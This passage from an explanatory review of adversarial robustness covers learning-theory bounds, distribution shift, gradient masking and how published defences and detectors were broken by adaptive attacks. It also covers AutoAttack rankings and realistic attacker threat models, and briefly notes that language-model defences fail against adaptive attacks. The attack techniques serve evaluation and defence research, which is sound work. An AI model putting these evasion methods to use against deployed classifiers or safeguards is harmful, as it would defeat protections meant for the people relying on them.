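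In August 2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed the factor v* for cases where some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. In September, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gave an independent proof and also reached the optimal rate for cases where even the best classifier makes robust errors. Robust learning therefore has the same distribution-free rates as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, for any perturbation map. The rates are v/η in the first case and v/η² in the second.

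### Why voting works

Both proofs use bagging, which trains a classifier on each of many random selections from the training set and combines their predictions by vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each example has a 50% chance of being included in a selection. The exact version uses all 2^m subsets of the m training examples.

Their proof tests the vote on unseen examples. Suppose some classifier in the class makes no robust errors on the m examples. For each example in turn, they remove it, train a classifier on every subset of the others, and check whether an attacker can fool the vote on the removed example. An example is hard if the attack succeeds. Let q be the number of hard examples, and for each one fix an input that fools the vote.

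1. If an example is hard, at least half of the subsets without it produce a classifier that fails on its damaging input. Half of all subsets omit the example, so at least a quarter of all subsets fail on that input.
2. An average subset therefore fails on at least q/4 of the damaging inputs. This is possible only if at least one subset in 16 fails on q/5 or more of them.
3. A classifier never fails on an example from its own subset. To fail on a particular group of q/5 hard examples, a subset must have omitted all of them, and only a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.
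4. A class with VC dimension v can produce at most about (2.72q/v)^v different patterns of failure on q inputs. The subsets that fail on q/5 or more inputs therefore make up at most (2.72q/v)^v × 2^(−q/5) of the total.

Steps 2 and 4 require that last product to be at least 1/16. Once q reaches 60v, the halving outweighs the growth in the number of patterns and the product is too small, so at most 60v examples can be hard. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million training examples, at most 600 examples can be hard, so the expected robust error on a new example is at most 0.06%.

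This calculation doesn't depend on how many inputs each perturbation set contains, because the proof requires only one damaging input per hard example.

### Why this doesn't contradict the earlier example

The distribution in Schmidt and coauthors' example is unusually easy to learn without an attacker. The distribution-free rate has to cover the hardest distributions, which need a great deal of data even in ordinary learning. For linear classifiers on 10,000 values, the VC dimension is 10,001, so the general rate allows for tens of thousands of examples with or without an attacker. Going from one example to ten is a large increase for that distribution, but ten is still far below the general limit.

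The guarantee is also relative to the best classifier in the class. If every classifier in the class has a high robust error, more data won't help. The new proofs therefore don't rule out having to give up some ordinary accuracy for robustness, which Tsipras and colleagues showed can happen.

### Why it doesn't yet help with neural networks

The proofs assume that the learner can always find the classifier with the fewest robust errors on a set of training examples. For a neural network, even checking one example exactly for a robust error is NP-hard, and Montasser describes adversarial training as a heuristic for finding this classifier.

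The number of voters is another obstacle. With 50,000 training images, the exact version would need 2^50,000 classifiers, a number with more than 15,000 digits. Sampling the subsets at random reduces this to roughly v* classifiers, but v* can be exponential in v. Montasser proved that, in the worst case, any method that learns about the class only through training runs needs at least v* of them, however many examples it has. Ordinary learning can reach its optimal rate with three training runs. For many natural classes v* is much smaller than the worst case, and for linear classifiers it is about the same as v.

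The bound is also too weak for networks of realistic size. For two-class linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, 60v is about 184,000, more than the number of training images, so the bound gives no information. Large networks typically have much higher VC dimensions. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether voting among adversarially trained networks improves robustness on new images, but their proof doesn't show that it does.

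### Bounds for a new distribution

The results on robust learning assume that the attacker can change each image only within a limit, and that the images come from the training distribution before the attacker changes them. The second assumption fails under a distribution shift. Theorists call the training distribution the source and the new one the target.

A well-known bound by Ben-David and coauthors splits the error on the target into three parts. For every classifier h in a class,

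target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. D is the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs of classifiers. λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

The proof compares h with h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

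A developer can estimate the source error from labelled training data, and D from unlabelled pictures. But λ depends on the target's labels, which the developer lacks. Suppose two hospitals take identical scans, but one records disease as 1 and the other as 0. D is zero because the scans are the same. Any classifier that labels a scan correctly for one hospital labels it incorrectly for the other, so λ is 1. A model with no errors at the first hospital would get every scan wrong at the second, and unlabelled scans would not reveal the problem.

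Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse the problem using the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance by which one has to move the source data to turn them into the target data. They consider the excess loss, which is a model's average loss on the target minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve there. For ordinary training,

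excess loss ≤ L × W + (J_S − J_T) + sampling error

where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data move, and J_S and J_T are the lowest achievable losses on the source and the target. More data reduce only the sampling error. Li and colleagues also give an example in which the excess loss grows exactly in line with L × W, so the bound can't be improved in general. As with λ, a developer can't work out W or J_T from the training data.

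### Preparing for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model against a set of possible target distributions, because the true one is unknown. It minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance r of the training data. This limits only the average distance that examples move, whereas adversarial training limits how far each example can move.

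If the target lies within distance r, Li and colleagues' bound replaces the term L × W with a penalty equal to the most that the best source model's loss could rise within that distance. The penalty grows with r, so preparing for larger shifts weakens the guarantee for small ones.

Their main simulation concerns a shop with room for 105 units that stocks two products, A and B, each with an average demand of 50 units. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for A and 5 for B. For simplicity, suppose that demand is exactly 50 units of each before the shift. An ordinary plan stocks 50 of each. If the shop expects a shift of up to 16 units in an unknown direction, the plan with the lowest worst-case cost stocks about 48 of A and 57 of B, because a shortage of B is more expensive.

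| Actual demand (A, B) | Cost of the ordinary plan (50, 50) | Cost of the robust plan (48, 57) |
|---|---|---|
| No shift (50, 50) | 0 | 13 |
| More demand for B (50, 66) | 80 | 51 |
| More demand for A (66, 50) | 48 | 61 |

Compared with the ordinary plan, the robust plan saves 29 if demand rises for B, but costs 13 more if demand rises for A or nothing changes. A lower worst-case cost would help against an attacker, who would pick one of the most expensive directions. But customers don't react to the shop's plan, and the real shift may well go in a direction that the robust plan makes more expensive.

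In Li and colleagues' simulations, where demand also varied at random, the method did well on average when they knew the size of the shift and picked its direction at random, because the savings on product B outweighed the losses in other directions. When demand rose mainly for product A, the method at first performed about as well as ordinary planning, then did worse as the assumed shift grew, up to four times the true one. A designer who knows the likely direction can avoid this loss by planning for that direction. Li and colleagues prove that the penalty for preparing against the whole set exceeds the penalty for preparing against one expected distribution. The gap is roughly the worst-case loss in the set minus the loss under the expected distribution.

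### Declining to answer

Another approach makes no assumption about how far test inputs differ from training inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and coauthors proposed it in 2020, and Montasser, one of the coauthors, summarises it in the 2026 paper. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from an arbitrary test distribution. The model may abstain, and the goal is to make few errors on the test inputs while rarely abstaining on inputs from the training distribution. Without the second requirement, a model could avoid all errors by always abstaining.

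One way to do this is to look for classifiers that agree on the training examples but disagree on the test inputs. In the earlier toy example, frogs lie between 0 and 100 and trucks between 110 and 210. A cut at 101 and a cut at 109 both fit the training data perfectly but classify 105 differently, so the model abstains if an attacker submits 105. It still answers almost all ordinary inputs, because hardly any fall where the classifiers disagree.

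This protects against attacks of any size as well as natural shifts, but it requires the correct labels to follow some classifier in the class. At 250, every cut that fits the training data gives "truck", so the model answers "truck", which is wrong if the inputs there are really buses. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the model abstains on the test distribution. After a large shift, it might refuse to classify most of the new images, and an attacker could cause refusals on purpose. For neural networks, searching for classifiers that disagree is also a hard optimisation problem.

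The table compares the assumptions and limits of these guarantees.

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The perturbation has an ℓ2 length below R | The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, with at most a 0.1% chance that R is too large | The answer may be wrong, and the model may abstain |
| Lipschitz networks and bound propagation | The perturbation stays within a budget under a stated norm | The answer stays the same, with no sampling uncertainty | Ordinary accuracy falls, and some safe predictions have no certificate |
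| Robust learning (Montasser; Hanneke and Shaeiri) | New images come from the training distribution, and the learner knows the perturbation map | Robust error approaches that of the best classifier in the class at the ordinary rate | No efficient method exists for neural networks |
| Domain adaptation bound | One classifier works well on both source and target | Target error is at most source error + D + λ | Estimating λ requires labels from the target |
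| Distributionally robust optimisation | The target lies within distance r of the source | The bound on excess loss no longer grows with the size of the shift | The developer has to guess r, and preparing for the worst can raise the loss under the real shift |
| Learning with abstention | Correct labels follow a classifier in the class, and unlabelled test inputs are available | Few errors on any test inputs, and few refusals on ordinary ones | The model may refuse most inputs after a shift |

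## How is each kind of robustness tested, and why do defences fail?

A test on shifted data estimates an average, so ordinary sampling theory applies. If a model correctly labels a fraction p of n independently drawn images, the standard error of that fraction is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is largest when p is one half, so with 10,000 images it is at most 0.5 percentage points. A score of 80% on 10,000 photographs taken in fog is therefore very likely within one point of the model's accuracy on all photographs from the same source. The score may not hold for thicker fog elsewhere, but repeating the test on the same kind of fog will give nearly the same result.

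A test under attack has another source of error, which more images can't reduce. The attack may miss damaging changes that a better one would find, so the test gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, while its designers have to show that no attack can succeed.

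Carlini and colleagues therefore want designers to test against an attacker who has unlimited patience and knows how the defence works. Cryptographers make the same assumption about the attacker's knowledge, which they call Kerckhoffs' principle. A designer may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as random numbers generated for each image. An attack that uses knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

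### Gradient masking

The toy model that distinguishes frogs from trucks adds up 3,072 colour values with weights of +1 or −1. If its designer rounds the score to the nearest hundredth, hardly any predictions change, but the score now moves in steps and its slope is zero almost everywhere. PGD uses the slope to choose a direction, so it makes no progress, and the model appears almost perfectly robust in the test.

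The frog with a score of 10 is as vulnerable as before, because changing every colour value by 0.0033 in the right direction still brings the score below zero. An attacker can also recover the missing slopes easily. If they raise one colour value by 0.1, the score changes by 0.1, and the rounding doesn't hide it.

This is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to an attacker but the damaging changes still exist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use a similar rounding example. They also found a published defence that masked its gradients by accident. It applied log(exp(z)) to the network's outputs, which returns z unchanged in exact arithmetic but made the gradients unstable on a computer. Removing this step broke the defence.

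Extreme confidence can also mask gradients. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts each logit z into a probability proportional to e^z. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying all three logits by 200 leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The computed gradient of the usual loss is then zero.

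Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every input value, which made PGD ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, which does not change any prediction, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

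Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masked gradients:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack that ignores the gradient does better than one that uses it.
- Random sampling finds errors that a gradient search misses.
- Some images survive an attack with no limit on the size of the change.

The last sign appeared in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers used in voting. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the picture with any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. One network still classified 16% of images correctly, which means the attack failed to find changes that must exist.

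Well-behaved gradients don't prove that a model is robust. Durgule tracked projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks on adversarially trained models. The models' robust accuracies differed substantially, but the loss rose in much the same way on all of them, and the gradients were about equally stable from step to step.

### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were described as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two, adversarial training and a closely related method, held up.

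The attacks used three techniques. Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as a filter that cleans the image. The attacker runs this step as usual to get the prediction, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a filter changes the image only slightly, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. Against defences that change the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Against defences that run a long loop, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't pass through the loop.

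One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding seemed to keep 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The BPDA attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained the model against a weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist strong perturbations.

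Two years later, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences. They needed no new technical tools, but no single attack would have worked on all 13. They blamed the way researchers tested their defences. Many had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

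One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask its gradients. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps and its slope at any one point is almost meaningless. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall slope by averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. After 100 steps, their attack had reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

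The table compares the original claims for four defences with the results of adaptive attacks. The budgets are all about 8/255.

| Defence | Original claim | Adaptive attack | Who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more typical one (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
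| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Another of the 13 defences was so random that an attacker didn't need to change the image. The defence misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, and the outcome could differ at each attempt. At a 5% error rate, submitting the same image 14 times gives a more than 50% chance of at least one error.

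Most of the defences, as published, added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues don't conclude that the ideas behind them are worthless. Some might help in another form, but a designer would need a strong adaptive test to show it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a test that researchers could run without tuning it for each model. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

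1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the usual loss.
2. The same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest damaging change.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model.

The self-adjusting PGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, and restarts from the best point so far. The loss in the second attack is

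−(z_y − z_o) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the logit of the true class, z_o is the largest logit of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class correct, the loss is −0.5. With 400, 200 and 0, it is still −0.5, so multiplying the logits no longer hides the slope.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

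RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models. Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models that make random choices when classifying, and models that run an optimisation loop for each image. No standard attack works reliably on these models. The ranking for common corruptions doesn't need to exclude models for this reason, because it only averages accuracy over a fixed set of corrupted images.

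AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that meet the rules. Its designers added a warning that appears when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. A k-winners-take-all model triggered this warning. The original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 starting points lowered accuracy to 7.40%.

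### The current leader and its rivals

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Another entry was the same model with an add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. It had a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but ranked second because a stronger attack, combining AutoAttack's version of PGD with BPDA, had reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

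The same has happened to other add-ons. In each row of the table, the add-on appears to make the original model more robust under AutoAttack, but the modified model scores below the original under the best known attack. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate ranking for that dataset, which has 100 classes.

| Add-on | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Original model, best known attack |
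|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

An attacker could attack the stable neural ODE simply by computing perturbations on the original model and transferring them to the modified one, so the apparent gains seem to come from masked gradients. The figures for the original models are also upper bounds, and may fall if someone finds a better attack.

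The model that looks best depends on which column of the ranking a reader checks. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still described the MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.28%, because the paper used only the AutoAttack scores. All 98 CIFAR-10 models that the paper took from the ranking date from 2018 to 2024, so the ranking may also miss more recent progress.

### Recent re-evaluations

Researchers still find masked gradients in newer defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes work by Kassis and coauthors on defences that use a diffusion model to remove perturbations before classification. Tests of these defences had computed the gradient through the diffusion model incorrectly, which made attacks look weaker than they were. The review also cites evidence that TRADES, an established adversarial training method, can mask gradients in some settings, making it appear more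 robust than it is.

Adaptive attacks do not always defeat a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. One method, Hyperprior, had masked its gradients, and its accuracy collapsed under adaptive attacks. Two methods that produce more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. At a budget of 16/255, however, an attack using approximate gradients was sometimes more effective against one of these two methods than an attack using true gradients, which suggests some masking at large budgets.

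AutoAttack remains a common check. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses it to test a fast method of adversarial training, which reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a small network. FAB and Square Attack found no errors that the two versions of PGD had missed. Square Attack would probably have found some if the gradients had been masked.

Some language-model defences also block nearly all of a fixed set of known attacks but fail against attacks designed to defeat them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence for systems that handle both images and text yet combines a proof of robustness, robustness in practice and the ability to scale to large models.

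### Detecting unusual inputs

A system could detect suspicious images and refuse to classify them, rather than try to classify every image correctly. This can work well for a passive shift. Suppose fog lowers the contrast of photographs, and a detector with a contrast threshold flags 95% of foggy pictures and 1% of clear ones. Fog does not change in response to the detector, so if next winter's fog is similar, the detector will flag about 95% of those pictures too.

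An attacker can treat the threshold as one more requirement and look for a change that makes the classifier wrong while keeping the contrast high enough. In general, the attacker adds the detector's suspicion score to the objective and searches for a change that raises the classifier's loss while keeping the score low. A detector is also a classifier, with "normal" and "suspicious" as its classes, so it makes errors that the attacker can find. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors this way in 2017.

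Tramèr and colleagues describe a later example, a detector by Roth and coauthors, who had noticed that adversarial examples respond to noise differently from ordinary images. The detector adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. It appeared to catch 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255.

Adding noise to the input reveals ordinary attacks. PGD raises the loss as far as it can, which makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class, and noise then lowers that confidence a lot. Attacks that search for the smallest damaging change stop just past the decision boundary, where a little noise often reverses the prediction.

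To avoid both, Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match it. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version that used ten sources of noise. They then made the logits also match under noise, by averaging over random draws of the noise. The detector caught none of these attacks, although it still flagged a few ordinary images.

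A defence against perturbations may make natural shifts harder to detect. A simple detector rejects any image for which the classifier's highest probability is low. Croce and colleagues tested this detector on CIFAR-10 models with unfamiliar pictures, such as house numbers and textures. Several methods of training against ℓ∞ attacks made the detector worse at separating these pictures from CIFAR-10 images. The detector worked about as well on models trained against ℓ2 attacks as on ordinary models.

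### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Florian Tramèr proved in 2021 that a robust detector would imply a robust classifier. Suppose a classifier and detector together withstand changes of up to ε to an image x. They accept x and label it correctly, and after any change of up to ε they either still give the correct label or reject the image. We can then build a classifier that never rejects an attacked version of x and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

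1. Take the attacked image x′, which lies at most ε/2 from x.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Since the detector accepts that image, its label must be correct.

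This result can be used to check claims about detectors. Suppose a new detector seems to give a CIFAR-10 system 80% robust accuracy at 16/255, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defence. The result would then imply that there is a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 8/255, well above the current record of 73.71%. It is more likely that the test missed an attack.

The argument doesn't prove the claim false, because nobody could run the classifier it describes. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so the search in step 2 may have to cover 17^3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist in principle even if no equally robust classifier is fast enough to use.

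### Attacks outside the tested set

Even a perfect test covers only the perturbation set it uses. A model that withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 may still fail if an attacker rotates the image or makes large changes to a few pixels. Athalye and colleagues note this limitation of adversarial training, although they could not break it within the perturbation limit it was trained for.

Researchers have to design new attacks to test a model against ones it was not trained for. In 2019, Daniel Kang and coauthors introduced several, including fog and snow attacks in which an optimiser adjusts the pattern until the classifier fails. ImageNet-C, by contrast, draws its fog at random.

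An average over several types of attack can hide a weakness to one of them. Suppose a model keeps 80% accuracy against nine types of attack and 5% against a tenth. Its average accuracy is 72.5%, but an attacker who can use any of the ten will use the tenth and reduce accuracy to 5%.

*Auto-ART* describes a larger comparison, MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and coauthors tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Newer training methods had improved average performance, but in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing. Later work by Dai and coauthors lets a model adapt as new attacks appear. Such a model's worst-case robustness remains an open problem, and if it learns about an attack only after someone has used it, it is vulnerable until it adapts.

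Carlini and colleagues accept that small norm-limited changes do not match what real attackers do, but still consider them a useful test because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. A good score is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the test covers no other kind of change.

### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why robust accuracy on a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 was still only about 70%. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated images, varying how closely the images resembled real ones. They then fitted the loss with a formula. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

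L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, E corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also used the formula to decide how to divide computing power between a larger network and more images. The model they planned this way reached 73.71%, up from a previous record of 71.07%. They estimate that reaching the ceiling would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used. Better methods could reduce that number, and a forecast fitted to one family of networks may not hold for others.

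### When the attack changes the right answer

To find out what explains the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues used the human test mentioned earlier and classed 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best model as invalid. Three members of the research team labelled each image and gave their confidence, and GPT-4 also labelled it. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The invalid images make up about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of them, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

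The three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly on average. Assuming they would have labelled all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. This suggests that much of the remaining error comes from images whose original label no longer fits.

The human figure is uncertain, however, because the study had only three raters, all of whom worked on the project. They also misread some of the unaltered images. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against perturbations chosen to fool them.

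When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The new figure is probably too high, because they checked only the images the model got wrong. Some of the 7,371 images it got right may also have become invalid. The benchmark counts those as correct because the model kept the original label, so removing them would lower the score.

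Perturbations within a norm budget of 8/255 preserve the true label of most CIFAR-10 images, but not all. How often they change the label depends partly on the model under attack. Perturbations computed for an ordinary network usually look like faint static, but Gaziv and coauthors found in 2023 that those computed for a robust network are more likely to mislead people. As models become more robust, more of their remaining errors may be ones that people would also make.

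A smaller budget would produce fewer invalid images, but it would also exclude larger changes that leave most pictures perfectly recognisable. Bartoldson and colleagues propose limiting attacks to images that still fit their original label. Someone would then have to check each attacked image against its label, which is the work researchers hoped to avoid by using norms.

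## Which systems face an attacker, and how do standards and law treat the difference?

Norm budgets let researchers score a model without relabelling every attacked image, but real attackers have no reason to stay within them. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues examined what inputs attackers could submit to real products. They concluded that most papers on defences studied an abstract game with no clear link to any specific security problem.

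### Five levels of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they may submit, and give examples for four of the five levels.

| Level | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
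| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | An innocent-sounding advertisement that gives a voice assistant a command |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or still does a certain job | Spam, which has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Only the first two levels require the attacker to start from an original input. A spammer who puts an advertisement in a picture can design the whole picture to get past the filter, so there is no original from which to measure ε.

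The level can depend on the surroundings as well as the model. The attack on the voice assistant has to sound innocent only if someone is in the room and the device doesn't reply aloud. If nobody is listening, the attacker can play any sound, so the attack is unconstrained.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found none. An attacker may prefer a faint change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover. But if the faint change fails, they can try a more visible one or start from another picture.

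### Restrictions that real attackers don't face

More than fifty of the surveyed defence papers used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may add a perturbation within a norm bound.

Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can alter the video much more freely. The stream has to get past a program that compares it with the original broadcast, but people watching for free will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Pirates do make changes like these. A classifier that withstands changes of 8/255 per colour value may still fail on all of them.

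Many papers mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs blow down in storms too, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Carlini and colleagues add that few people would gain financially from harming self-driving cars.

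Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes so many colour values that the perturbation usually has a large norm.

Gilmer and colleagues warn that if a defence lowers ordinary accuracy, it helps an attacker who submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. At the error rates in Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the attacker would need about 6 random images on average against the adversarially trained model, compared with 18 against the ordinary one.

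Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best MNIST defence of the time, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When Gilmer's group changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, the digits stayed readable but the network got every image wrong. Adding a randomly placed line also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and without access to its weights.

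One recommendation is to start from a real system and its likely attackers. The best protection may then be outside the classifier. For example, a phone can check the depth of a face as well as its picture, and a voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command.

### Reasons to study small perturbations anyway

A precise limit on the allowed change provides the minimum test that Carlini and colleagues defend, and it also lets critics refute a claim about a defence. If a designer claims only that a model withstands "content-preserving" changes, critics may produce an image that makes the model fail and then have to argue about whether its content survived.

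The minimum-test argument holds only if real attackers can do everything the simulated attacker can. Real attackers usually have fewer limits on what they can change, but they often know less about the model. A filter with secret weights might fail a white-box test and still stop most people who have to guess, so failing the test doesn't prove that a system is insecure in practice. The MNIST experiment shows that passing it doesn't prove security either.

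Small perturbations also have uses outside security. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search might find it. They also use attacks to compare models with people, since a model can match human accuracy on ordinary images and still fail after changes that hardly affect a person.

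Gilmer and colleagues do not object to this kind of research, but they want researchers to present it as work on machine learning rather than security. Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, adds that basic research on small perturbations may help security later. He had hoped that solutions to this simple problem would carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 the best solutions mostly did not.

Goodfellow also disagrees with his co-authors, who expect a model with errors in a larger part of the input space to be easier to attack. He replies that the size of that part rarely matters, and that an attacker cares more about whether the inputs that cause errors are easy to find, work repeatedly and fool other models too. The fast gradient sign method produces a single point for each image, which has no volume, yet that point fools most undefended models.

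### Incidents and laboratory demonstrations

Spam is the best-documented case of real attackers changing inputs to evade a classifier. Spammers have misspelled suspicious words and hidden their text inside pictures, and some filter designers have built defences against those particular tricks. Malware authors also disguise their programs, though not every detector they face uses machine learning.

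Phishing pages imitate the websites of banks and other companies to collect passwords. In a 2023 paper, Apruzzese and coauthors examined real phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector. The pages' creators had used simple tricks, such as blurring a company's logo.

A paper by Apruzzese and coauthors from industry and universities states in its title that real attackers don't compute gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they had been unable to identify any attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients, and the system isn't designed to answer their queries. The measurements it uses also depend on one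 another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The 2026 paper describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attack.

This evidence covers only attackers who were noticed. A successful computed perturbation might look like an ordinary mistake and leave little trace. An attacker may also do well without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a laboratory attack that used gradients to find which parts of a file were worth changing, and suggests that an attacker without them could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers less protection if the attacker can make many attempts.

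*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases presented as real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue called MITRE ATLAS. In some, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

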